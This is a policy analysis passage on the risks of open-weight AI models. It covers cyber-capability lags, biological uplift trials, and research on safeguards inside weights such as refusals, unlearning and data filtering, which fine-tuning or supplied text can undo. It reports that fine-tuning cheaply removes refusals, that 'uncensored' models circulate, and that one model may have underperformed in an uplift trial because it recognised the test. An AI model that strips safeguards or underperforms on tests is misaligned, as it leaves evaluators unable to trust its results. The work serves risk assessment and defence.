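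The window for Mythos Preview's abilities began for selected organisations in April 2026. It partly closed in July, when Kimi K3's weights made an occasional full attack possible, and closed more completely in November with Kimi K3.1 Pro. The window for Mythos 5's abilities lasted about five months.

Open models already have another closed-model result to match. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both OpenAI models broke into the Zero Energy network in every run they completed. GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Unlike The Last Ones, the network has no deliberately planted route for an attacker to find. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) adds that the network's designers worked through likely threats and had the design reviewed for security.

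In Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. The test still had no security team watching, OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off, and a setup error gave the model a head start. Even so, the results suggest a large improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol, which had no successes.

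Four to seven months from the date of that report would be April to July 2027, or somewhat earlier if counted from the release of GPT-6 Astra. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, whose assessment Martin quotes, also expects open-weight models to match today's best closed models in 2027. The estimate is as uncertain as the one for 2026, and organisations would do better to prepare their security for the early end of the range.

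### Cryptographic discoveries in closed models

In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They made the discoveries separately, while testing unreleased models. The companies told the US government first, named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards designed to withstand quantum computers.

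For now, only closed models have publicly demonstrated this capability, and their developers can restrict it. Martin reports that on 8 December Anthropic announced it would bar all customers from using Claude to look for ways to break encryption. The US National Security Agency had reportedly urged AI companies to limit this kind of research.

The four-to-seven-month lag is not a reliable estimate here. AISI's narrow tasks include some cryptography, but solving a prepared exercise is very different from discovering a weakness that specialists have missed. The models involved are also unreleased, so a lag counted from release hasn't started yet. An open model might take much longer to make a comparable discovery, or somebody might make one sooner because the announcement shows there is something to find.

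Keeping the models closed also protects the discoveries only while the methods stay secret. If a method leaked, an attacker could use it without a model capable of finding it. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought forward their switch to the newer standards to the first half of 2027. Other organisations that still use the affected algorithms will have to replace them too.

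## What open models add to biological risk

AISI can measure the lag in hacking because a model can attack a simulated network without hurting anyone. But nobody can safely let a person or a model attempt a biological attack from start to finish, so researchers test parts of the work and use harmless stand-ins for the rest.

The evidence also depends on the kind of model. Researchers can measure the uplift from general language models, which is how much better people do with the model than with the internet alone. Surveys of biological design tools have counted the tools and rated their potential for misuse, but they don't measure what a person achieves with one.

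### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

Before August 2025, developers mostly judged the danger of an open-weight model by how often it refused unsafe requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, the first study of its kind, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI instead tried to make gpt-oss-120b as dangerous as they could before the company published it.

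The researchers simulated an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars who can't build a comparable model from scratch. They trained a version of the model that almost never refused and was still as capable as before. Then they trained it further in biology and, separately, in hacking. They compared it with a version of OpenAI's closed model o3 without refusals, and with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

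On OpenAI's four biology tests, the retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people rarely write down, and did worse on the other three. (*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* puts gpt-oss 1.2 points behind on that test, but the study's own text puts it ahead.) On four tests from SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, it was about level with o3 and three to five points above R1-0528 with web browsing. It was well below human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. It also did worse than o3 at hacking.

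OpenAI had judged o3 itself to be below its "High" level in both areas. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of new biological capability but would not significantly advance what was already available. That finding contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

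OpenAI gave the extra training only to gpt-oss. The rival open models would probably have improved with it too, so the study overstates gpt-oss's lead over them. This strengthens OpenAI's conclusion about marginal risk, but it is less reassuring about open models in general, because an attacker could have put the same effort into any of them. gpt-oss also failed to beat o3, the closed model used for comparison, but o3 was no longer at the frontier. OpenAI was already treating a newer model, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology.

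### How newer open models change that conclusion

Releasing gpt-oss today would add essentially no biological risk, because much stronger open models are available. The 2025 result was reassuring because even a determined attacker couldn't push gpt-oss clearly past o3, but that probably no longer holds for the best open models.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model's overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released several months after it began treating a model as High in biology. GLM-5.2 correctly answered 91% of graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, and the three closed American models in the comparison scored between 91% and 96%. The Next Web reported that SaferAI put GLM-5.2 only a few months behind the leading closed models on biology tasks. These results don't prove that GLM-5.2 would reach OpenAI's High level. General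 science questions are a rough guide to dangerous ability, and Concordia AI rated another open model, the August version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, below the leading models in biology. Still, it would be surprising if every open model had stayed below a level that closed models passed in mid-2025.

Unlike Wallace and colleagues, CAISI left every model's trained refusals in place. Its test of sensitive biological questions measured whether a model complied and how much detail it gave, but not whether the answers were right, so a wrong answer would get the same poor safety score as an equally detailed correct one. GLM-5.2 complied less often than the other Chinese models but much more often than the American ones. Publicly known jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed, which suggests that casual misusers would gain less from them than they might expect.

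SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* covers refusals more widely, with 52 models from ten developers. Refusal rates on the dangerous questions ranged from under 10% to nearly 100%, and no open-weight model came close to the top of that range. These rates give some indication of how careful a developer is, but once someone has a private copy of a model, how much its advice helps them matters more.

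### Novices in the laboratory

By early 2025, models were beating specialists on written tests. OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties (METR, 2026). It was unknown whether a novice could use such answers to do laboratory work, and Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, ran the largest public trial of this question.

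*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks on five tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use frontier models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Nobody taught either group how to do the work. The models ran without the filters that normally screen for dangerous biology, so the conditions were fairly close to those of using a private copy of an open-weight model.

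Four of the people with AI (5.2%) and five of those without it (6.6%) completed the core sequence. With so few successes, the trial could reliably detect only a large effect, so it doesn't show that AI didn't help, though it is often read that way. Even if AI had doubled the completion rate to about 13%, a trial of this size would have missed statistical significance more than half the time.

In the partial results, the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked and had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, though none of those differences was statistically significant in the full group. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the data, they estimated that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing that few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the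 planned one. These results suggest that mid-2025 models probably helped somewhat but almost certainly didn't turn novices into competent virologists.

The participants didn't seem to think the models made a big difference either. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, and the AI users found the models less helpful in the eighth week than in the second.

An earlier pilot provides even weaker evidence in the same direction. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) gave ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory a harmless three-day task. Three of the five people with OpenAI's o1 finished on the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. The paper reports that after a second attempt the totals were four and three, but its description of the internet group's attempts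 shows only two people finishing. An expert also helped people who got stuck, which would tend to hide any benefit from the AI.

In the Active Site trial, participants who had AI access sent an average of 23 prompts a day over 39 sessions, or roughly 900 each. A novice who needed that much help from a hosted service would give its provider weeks of chances to notice what they were doing.

### Why the written tests gave a different answer

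Novices gain far more from AI on computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices problems from eight biology tests, with up to 13 hours for the longest ones. Ten people without a science background answered the written questions, sometimes with AI and sometimes with only the internet. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds, did the programming tasks either with or without AI. Novices were 4.16 times as accurate with AI as with only the internet.

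Novices using the models also beat experts on three of the four tests where a comparison was possible. This is less alarming than it sounds because the novices had ample time, while the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices weren't using the models' full capabilities. Nearly 90% of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards on the closed models. If that was typical of mid-2025, publishing the weights of equivalent models would have given people less new access than the contrast between open and closed models suggests.

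Novices' lack of manual skill could explain why there was a fourfold gain on a computer but almost none at the bench. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, checked this explanation against the Active Site participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. They looked at one task that begins with a planning decision on a computer and continues at the bench.

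Of the 77 people with AI, 60 got as far as requesting materials. Active Site had recorded 56 of them as choosing correctly, but many had requested several options, some right and some wrong, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 started the lab work with a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded. Their success rate was 41%, compared with 21% for all 56. So 27 of the 44 failures that looked like a lack of practical skill began with a bad plan, and the models had frequently given incorrect advice.

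Some of those 27 would no doubt have failed even with good advice. The reanalysis also covers only one of the five tasks, so it can't show that better advice would have got many more people through the whole sequence. But bad advice is a much less lasting obstacle than poor manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes and answer badly worded questions better, and they expect a new trial to find greater uplift. This seems likely, though a right answer in a re-run conversation doesn't show that a model would help someone complete an experiment.

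The British government's tests give some support to that expectation. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that non-experts were almost five times as likely to write workable plans for one difficult kind of virology experiment with AI as with the internet alone. AISI checked the plans in a real laboratory. It also found in internal studies that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks, but this doesn't by itself show that AI helped, because five people in Active Site's internet group also succeeded.

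The published trials used closed models, so applying their results to open weights requires an inference, though a fairly safe one here. If GLM-5.2 is comparable to a closed model from December 2025, its advice should be at least as good as that of most models Active Site's participants had in summer 2025. In that case, their results are closer to a lower bound than an estimate of how much today's best open models can help a novice.

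### Biological design tools are mostly open already

A ban on publishing the weights of frontier language models would not affect most biological design tools. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a count of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries, with almost as many released in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years. Most of these tools have nothing to do with weapons.

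Bengio and colleagues report that 23% of the highest-performing tools have high potential for misuse, and that 61.5% of those are fully open source. About one in seven of the leading tools therefore is fully open and has high potential for misuse. A survey of 375 tools found safeguards of any kind in only 3%, or about 11. The misuse ratings are experts' assessments of what a tool could contribute, so they depend more on judgement than the novice trials do. They include no control group and no estimate of how much further a trained biologist would get with the tool than without it.

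The idea of a lag between open and closed models also makes less sense here. In December 2025 the University of Washington's Institute for Protein Design released RFdiffusion3 as open-source software. According to NTI (2026), a nonprofit concerned with nuclear and biological threats, it combines abilities that used to require several models and runs about ten times faster than its predecessor. NTI calls progress in the field incremental, and most of the benefit goes to medicine and basic research. But when a leading tool is open from the start, defenders don't get months of warning while only a few companies have it.

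The difficulty of using these tools has partly protected the public so far. Users need to know which tool to choose, how to run it and whether the output makes sense. General models are now reducing the need for that expertise. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes language-model agents that can increasingly carry out design work with these tools on their own, whereas GPT-4 could only explain the steps. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for AI agents in biology, instructions that a model wrote for a laboratory robot worked in all three harmless runs. Three runs are very few, but they tested a physical result.

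The distinction between the two routes is therefore weakening. A person could run an open-weight agent and an open design tool on the same private machine, with no provider monitoring either. GovAI also points out that agents increase what experts can achieve by letting them try many more designs. Experts may matter more than novices, because they already have the practical skills that Active Site's participants lacked and may need only the specialist knowledge or extra labour that a model supplies. Both laboratory trials tested novices, so they provide no evidence about how much experts would gain.

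### The dispute over bottlenecks

Romero-Severson and colleagues regard skill as one of the main barriers to an untrained person making a biological weapon. They note that equipment and ingredients are a weaker barrier than for nuclear weapons, because governments can control the supply of fissile material. Others put more weight on materials, since an attacker has to obtain them without attracting attention, and many suppliers of synthetic DNA screen their orders.

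The Active Site trial provides little evidence about how hard it is to obtain materials, because it supplied them. Participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory with an inventory to choose from, and they didn't have to hide their work. A real attacker would also have to obtain materials and equipment and avoid detection, so the 5% to 7% completion rate probably overstates what a novice could do alone in eight weeks, though it may be too low for someone with more time.

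Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that people overrate the protection that inexperience provides. They distinguish routine laboratory skills, which a novice can learn in weeks or months, from expert judgement, which takes years, and they think the simplest routes to misuse need only the routine skills. American universities awarded 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and thousands of students, some still at school, take part in an annual competition to engineer organisms. Because so many people already have routine laboratory skills, the difficulty of learning them can't be the main safeguard against misuse.

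This is right about individual skills, but it is harder to reconcile with a trial in which more than nine in ten people failed to complete the sequence after eight weeks of practice. Jia and colleagues could answer that bad advice caused many of the failures, which the reanalysis supports for one task, or that eight weeks is a short time for someone with serious intentions. Five people in the internet group succeeded, which shows that a few novices can learn this work without AI. That makes skill look like a weaker barrier, but it also leaves less risk for AI to add.

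Some of the disagreement is about whether to look at relative or absolute risk. Suppose an attempt needs a workable plan, the right materials and successful laboratory work, with probabilities *a*, *b* and *c*. If they are independent, the chance of success is

a × b × c.

If the plan works 10% of the time and each of the other two steps works 5% of the time, the chance of success is 0.025%, or one in 4,000. An AI model that made the plan four times as likely to work would raise that chance to 0.1%, or one in 1,000. The risk would have quadrupled, but an attempt would still nearly always fail. Which of these facts should guide policy depends on how many people would try and how bad a success would be.

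The independence assumption probably exaggerates the effect of better plans. People with good laboratory skills are more likely to know how to plan an experiment already, so much of the AI's help goes to people who will fail at a later step. Those later steps could also become easier.

Automation could make the laboratory step easier. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) discusses AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University where AI agents turn a plain-language request into an experiment and run the equipment. Its user needs less practical skill than someone at a bench. But people built the laboratory, supplied it and repaired its machines, and the demonstrations involved only DNA and related molecules, not living cells. The published work doesn't show that a novice could do anything dangerous with it. An automated laboratory also has an operator who can refuse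 a job, which makes it easier to supervise than a downloaded model.

### Why the biological timeline is uncertain

AI is already strong in the parts of biology that researchers can measure safely. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) finds that models give people substantial gains in design and large gains in information. The information gains are so large that the tests no longer distinguish between models. Gains across the full chain of work are low and uncertain, and they don't rise steadily from one model to the next, but in cyber the chance of success rises fairly predictably as models become more capable.

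It is still useful to know how far open models lag behind closed ones on written tests. SecureBio finds that frontier models have passed its human-expert baselines and are still improving. In a pre-release assessment of a new model, it recorded the highest score it had seen on its virology test. Open developers may match that score within months if they keep pace as they have in hacking, but this would only tell us when open models can give better written advice. Nobody has yet shown that a closed model produces a large gain in the laboratory, so we can't use the lag to estimate when an open model would.

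Laboratory trials are also slow. Active Site's participants started work on 26 June 2025, and the results came out nearly eight months later, on 18 February 2026. If open models lag in biology by about as much as they do in cyber, they could match the models tested in a trial before its results are published. A developer who waits for trial results before deciding whether to release a model's weights will usually be relying on results for older models.

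*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* suggests that Claude Opus 4.6 may have done worse in an uplift trial because it recognised the test. In February 2026 Anthropic couldn't confidently rule out that the model would help a moderately resourced state weapons programme, and it warned that ruling out the next level might soon be "difficult or impossible". The Threat Actor Profiling thesis cites this alongside David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, who told the Canadian House of Commons that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

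Even a clear trial result would leave the size of the added risk to judgement. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters what they would conclude if a repeat of the Active Site trial found that AI made novices five times as successful. They associated that result with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. The smaller multiple makes sense if novices using AI account for only part of the risk, or if other obstacles would still stop most of them. Casper and colleagues say it remains unclear how much risk open-weight models add compared with closed ones, and the biological trials don't resolve that question.

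The most useful next experiment would be a larger version of Active Site's trial that uses current models, including at least one open-weight model, and includes some participants who already have laboratory training. Researchers have not yet agreed on how to conduct such studies. NIST is taking comments on draft guidance for evaluating uplift until 22 February 2027. By then, developers will probably have released successors to the models used in any trial that began today.

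## Whether safeguards can be built into published weights

If a developer could publish a model without the dangerous ability, it would matter less who downloaded it and what they used it for. But anyone who has the weights can try to train the ability in. Casper and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, so a defence inside the weights can only increase the fine-tuning and data required. The value of such a defence depends on how large that increase is and how much useful ability the model loses.

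### Refusals, unlearning and resistance to tampering

Trained refusals are the most common safeguard, but they leave dangerous knowledge in the model, and further training easily undoes them, sometimes by accident. Tse and colleagues warn that fine-tuning a model on ordinary, harmless data can weaken its refusals.

Unlearning is further training meant to remove a finished model's knowledge of a subject, for example by scrambling its internal processing of text about that subject while leaving its other processing intact. In practice, it often only hides the knowledge. Casper and colleagues report that fine-tuning has consistently undone even the best refusal training and unlearning within dozens of steps, where a step is one update of the weights from a small batch of text.

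Some researchers train models to resist tampering, typically by simulating attacks during training and adjusting the weights until the attacks stop working. These researchers often report that a defence withstood training on thousands of examples. When other researchers have attacked such defences, the best has lasted only several hundred training steps. Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

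All three approaches start with a model that has already learned the dangerous material, whereas filtering the training data is meant to keep a model from learning it.

### *Deep Ignorance*

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested filtering by training several models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. Each had 6.9 billion parameters, the individual numbers that make up a model's weights. One model was trained on all the data, and the others were trained on filtered versions.

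The filter began with a list of keywords related to biological threats. The strictest version discarded every document that contained at least two of these keywords, which removed 8% to 9% of the documents. In a milder version, a small classifier reviewed some of the flagged documents and put the harmless ones back. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

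The researchers measured what the models had learned with a public multiple-choice test of knowledge that is relevant to biological weapons but fairly harmless in itself. A model without this knowledge can score 46% by always choosing the longest of the four answers, while random guessing would score 25%. So the researchers dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version in which the model never sees the options side by side. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. On tests outside biology, they did as well as the unfiltered model.

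The researchers then fine-tuned the models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of scientific text about the removed subjects. The filtered models resisted learning these subjects for more than ten times as long as models protected by unlearning. Fine-tuning on encyclopedia articles was enough to undo the unlearning, but the filtered models still lacked the removed knowledge after the same training.

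These models were small by current standards, and the researchers stopped training them once the unfiltered one scored 50% on the standard test. The researchers also tried teaching a model false information about biological threats, but found no convincing evidence that this improved on filtering.

### What 10,000 steps cost an attacker

In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that undoing the protection in O'Brien and colleagues' *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 in computing if the attacker already had suitable training text. They assume that an attack of the length O'Brien and colleagues tried would be enough. But O'Brien and colleagues describe their models as resisting attacks of that length, so fully undoing the protection might cost somewhat more.

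O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 training steps isn't much, because anyone who can run 100 can probably run thousands. They think the data may be the real obstacle. The test they used and its documents cost more than $200,000 to produce, and they suggest good training data for an attack might cost tens of thousands of dollars and need expert help.

If the data costs D, and the attacker needs n hours of computing at a price of c per hour, the attack costs

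D + c × n.

Suppose the data costs $50,000 and the computing $50. A defence that makes the attacker use 20 times as much computing raises the total from $50,050 to $51,000, or by about 2%. If the data is free, the total rises from $50 to $1,000, which is still cheap. Either way, requiring more computing alone doesn't protect much. A defence helps more if it also forces the attacker to find 20 times as much data. Even then, only the first attacker has to pay, because others can download the modified model.

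The data for biological design tools costs almost nothing, since most of the relevant protein sequences are in public databases. Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at AISI, trained protein models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the data. The filtered models were worse than the unfiltered ones at predicting viral sequences and, at the two largest sizes, at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but they did about as well on other proteins. The effect grew with model size, as scaling up improved the filtered models' predictions of viral mutation effects only 36% as much as it improved the unfiltered models' predictions.

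Fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored nearly all of the lost performance, and for the largest model it cost less than $80. The cost rose with model size, so it might become an obstacle for much larger models. The researchers tested just one family of models, and their measures are only distantly related to any ability to cause harm. Still, the result is discouraging for a safeguard that developers of design tools already rely on. The published versions of two well-known biological models, Evo 2 and ESM3, were trained without some viral data.

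Maiwald and colleagues conclude that society may also need to control access to the models or to the data. They found that removing data on one group of viruses mostly affected predictions about that group, so restricting data on a few dangerous ones might do little harm to other research. Restrictions would work best on data that nobody has published yet, because public databases are as hard to recall as public weights.

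### Finer filters

A filter that discards whole documents loses harmless text along with the harmful, and misses harmful sentences in documents it keeps. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. Their models, with up to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to have dangerous abilities worth measuring, so they tried to remove medicine while keeping biology.

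Their largest token-filtered model predicted medical text about as well as an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. The largest document-filtered model matched an ordinary model trained with about one-thirtieth. The token-filtered model scored close to chance on two medical exams and lost a little ability in biology, but no detectable ability in more distant subjects. An attacker needed 13 times as much text to restore its medical knowledge as to restore knowledge removed by unlearning. Document filtering was only 1.5 times as resistant as unlearning, a much smaller advantage than O'Brien and colleagues found.

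Rathi and Radford found that, after refusal training, a token-filtered model declined medical questions twice as often as an unfiltered one and still answered ordinary questions. For token filtering, this contradicts the worry that a filtered model can't refuse dangerous questions because it doesn't recognise them. The document-filtered model, however, refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

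Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, combined filtering with active suppression. They removed the most medical fifth of the training data, then used some of it against the model. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they added one that made the model worse at predicting medical text. These are the results for models with about a billion parameters:

| Method | Medical text needed to undo it | Extra error on biology questions |
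|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million tokens | 0.44 |
| Document filtering, then unlearning | 0.15 million tokens | 1.13 |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million tokens | 1.01 |
| Document filtering with suppression | 2.09 million tokens | 0.59 |

Suppression made the model about 20 times as resistant to attack as filtering alone, and harmed its performance on biology less than unlearning or token filtering did. The advantage over filtering was only threefold in the smallest model, so the method seems to improve with scale. But on medical exam questions, though not on medical text in general, token filtering had caught up with suppression by the end of the longest attacks.

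Very little fine-tuning was enough to defeat every method in the table. These figures are far smaller than the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, but the two experiments measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi measured how much fine-tuning a model needed to predict medical text as well as an unfiltered model, which itself knew little medicine. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a larger model could answer specific questions.

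Two million tokens was 0.01% of the tokens used to train the suppressed model. If that share stayed the same for a model trained on 10 trillion tokens, an attacker would need a billion tokens of suitable text, and that much may not exist on a narrow subject. Nobody has tested this, and relying on a trend from models this small would be rash.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, train a network to store its knowledge of each sensitive subject in a removable part. Text about virology, for example, mainly changes a small virology module during training, which the developer can delete before publishing the weights. The developer could keep the complete model on a hosted service for vetted biologists. A single training run produced five versions of a model, at about a fifth of the cost of filtering the data and training each version separately.

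In models of up to 5 billion parameters, deleting a module worked about as well as filtering, and it resisted fine-tuning much better than unlearning did. But the fine-tuning attack used only about half a million tokens, and Roland and colleagues expect a larger one to recover part of the removed ability.

They also tested what happens when the developer fails to label much of the sensitive text, which seems likely with data from the whole internet. Missing labels proved a serious weakness of filtering, and modules only partly fixed it. With half the labels missing, a filtered model learned the sensitive subjects about as well as an ordinary model 85% of the way through its training, and a modular model learned them about as well as an ordinary model 60% of the way through.

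### When the user supplies the knowledge

A model can use information in its prompt even if that information was filtered out of its training data. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and gave each model the relevant abstract. The filtered models answered the questions well. Unlearning held up better because it had impaired the models' ability to use such text, and combining it with filtering gave the best protection overall. But no defence they tried withstood fine-tuning and a supplied text together.

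A model with search tools can also look up knowledge that unlearning removed. *Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools* (2026) reports that unlearned models given tools such as web search scored almost as well on the removed knowledge as the original models with the same tools. The paper proposes training models not to look for the removed knowledge. Casper and colleagues had found no defence against this kind of lookup that also withstands tampering.

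These results weaken the case for filtering less than they seem to. O'Brien and colleagues designed their questions to be trivial for a non-expert who has the abstract, so the test shows only that a filtered model can understand text it is given, not that it could find the right paper, notice that another was wrong, or work out why an experiment had failed. They also point out that if a simple search is enough, the person could do that search without a model.

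Human experts search their own subjects better than novices do. Casper and colleagues think the same may be true of models, but they know of no direct test on large ones, and such a test would be worth running. In the laboratory trial with novices, both groups had the internet, and many of the people who also had AI still started with a bad plan. A filtered model might be no better than those novices at telling good advice from bad.

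### Why biology is easier to filter than hacking

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering training data works for precise knowledge that a model gets from a small part of that data, and fails for general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with a crime. Details about particular pathogens are a good example of such knowledge. A model that never reads them can't easily work them out from unrelated text such as history books and recipes, and most users will never notice the gap.

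Hacking depends much more on general skill. To break into a network, a model has to read code, notice where the code fails, write a program to test the idea and keep track of a long task. Programmers do all of this when they fix bugs. A developer could filter out descriptions of past attacks, but the model would still learn most of the skill from ordinary software, and the user could supply the descriptions later. Filtering out ordinary software too would make the model bad at programming, which is one of the main reasons people want it.

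The same skill is useful for defence. Investigating an attack requires recognising it, so a model without any hacking ability might have been of little use to Hugging Face after its break-in. Casper and colleagues list offensive and defensive cybersecurity as a case where it is unclear whether filtering can separate the harmful ability from the useful one. Roland and colleagues go further and write that clean separation "may be impossible regardless of method" when two abilities overlap substantially.

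Roland and colleagues included cybersecurity among their removable subjects, and that module worked about as well as the others. But their cybersecurity data consisted of research papers, and the shared part of the network still learned from ordinary code. They measured how well the model could predict the text of security papers, so the result is weak evidence of whether the model could find a flaw in a program.

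This makes it hard to see how Alibaba and Tencent can keep their promise to reduce the cyberattack abilities of the models they publish. They may manage it for the models as released, but none of these experiments suggests that the reduction would last after further training on security work.

Filtering has limits in biology too. Bengio and colleagues find that it seems to work better for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviours, and Casper and colleagues add that it has failed for some niche scientific topics. A developer may therefore have to filter out a whole field to remove its most dangerous part. Vaccine makers need much of the same virology, so they would have to use another model.

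### What a developer would need before promising a safe release

Casper and colleagues list 16 open technical problems in five groups:

| Group | Open problems |
|---|---|
| Training data | Which harms filtering can prevent; how to filter across languages, images and larger models; whether models can infer dangerous abilities from harmless data |
| Training methods | How to make unlearning survive tampering; how to plant false beliefs about dangerous procedures without side effects; how to stop a model using harmful information that it looks up |
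| Tests under tampering | How to build standard tests; which modifications to assume in the worst case; how to find the strongest attacks and defences; how to test thousands of models |
| Staged release | Whether users could reconstruct parts of a model that the developer keeps on its own servers; how to make such split models practical; whether special hardware or encryption can control use |
| Tracing models | How to make watermarks last; how to trace ancestry on a large scale; how to prove how a developer trained a model |

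A developer doesn't need to solve all of these problems. Since any safeguard can eventually fail, it could honestly promise only something like "nobody with less than a million dollars can get this ability from our model". To promise that, it would need to know that the model can't piece the ability together from harmless data. The safeguard would have to survive both fine-tuning and supplied information, which no published defence has done. The developer would also need to test the safeguard against the strongest attack that a million dollars could fund.

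This last requirement may be the hardest to meet. Researchers have mostly tested defences against fine-tuning, but people can modify weights in other ways, and a safeguard that resists one method may fail against another. For hacking, the developer would also have to show that it can separate offensive capabilities from defensive ones at all.

The problems of tracing and staged release matter less for such a promise. Watermarks don't change what a copy can do. Keeping part of a model on the developer's servers preserves some control, but only because that part is unpublished. Proof of training could let a developer show outsiders that it had filtered its data, which would be valuable once filtering was reliable.

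Few developers report working on any of this. Casper and colleagues read the documentation for ten of the most downloaded language models released in 2025. For six of the models, developers mentioned choosing training data for safety, but none mentioned training for tamper resistance. Only OpenAI, in its gpt-oss study, reported testing what its model could do after tampering. Developers may have done more than they reported, but Casper and colleagues think companies have little incentive to invest in safeguards that will only partly work.

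The lack of detail also slows research. Filtering worked well in *Deep Ignorance*, but OpenAI's researchers found that an attempt at it was ineffective for gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues suspect that the details of the filter matter, but they can't compare filters precisely because developers often don't disclose how much data they removed or how much computing power they used to do it.

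## What can still be monitored after release

No published safeguard reliably survives fine-tuning, so anyone monitoring a downloaded model must do so from outside the weights. The user gets the model from a website or another person, runs it on their own or rented hardware, and can do serious harm only by reaching something beyond that hardware, such as a company's network or a DNA supplier. Other people can observe some of these steps, but most of them see a download, a rental or an order, not what the user asked the model.

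Defenders can still detect harm without monitoring how people use a model. A company under attack can block the intruder without knowing which model is involved. But a government deciding whether a model's release was a mistake needs to know whether that model was involved, which is much harder to find out.

### Model-hosting sites

A company that hosts models, such as Hugging Face, can see the files people upload, how they describe them and how often others download them. It may know who has downloaded a model if the uploader requires an account, but it can't see what happens afterwards. Download records are also of little use to investigators when a model is popular. If police find gpt-oss-120b on an attacker's server, they won't learn much from a list of 3 million downloads a month.

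Outsiders can inspect whatever is public. In November 2026 the security firm malspark scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026). The scan found five "uncensored" models that someone had rigged to infect users' computers. Scanning every public model for malicious code is therefore feasible, but testing them all for dangerous abilities would be far more expensive because testers would have to run each one.

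Deciding which models to remove is difficult even when uploaders label them openly. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that in July the site hosted more than 6,500 models labelled as having had their safeguards removed. Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code, but a model that doesn't refuse requests wasn't necessarily designed for either purpose. In early October the company took down a model that its creator had explicitly marketed for cyberattacks. Others marketed in similar terms stayed up, and the company didn't answer questions about why.

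The copies matter more as the underlying models improve. Stokel-Walker cites Anthropic's findings that GLM-5.3 wrote working exploits for known browser flaws in 12% of attempts and, in a separate test, complied with every harmful request once its safeguards were removed. Still, a ban on all such models would hurt defenders whose work looks like an attack, as Hugging Face's did after its break-in.

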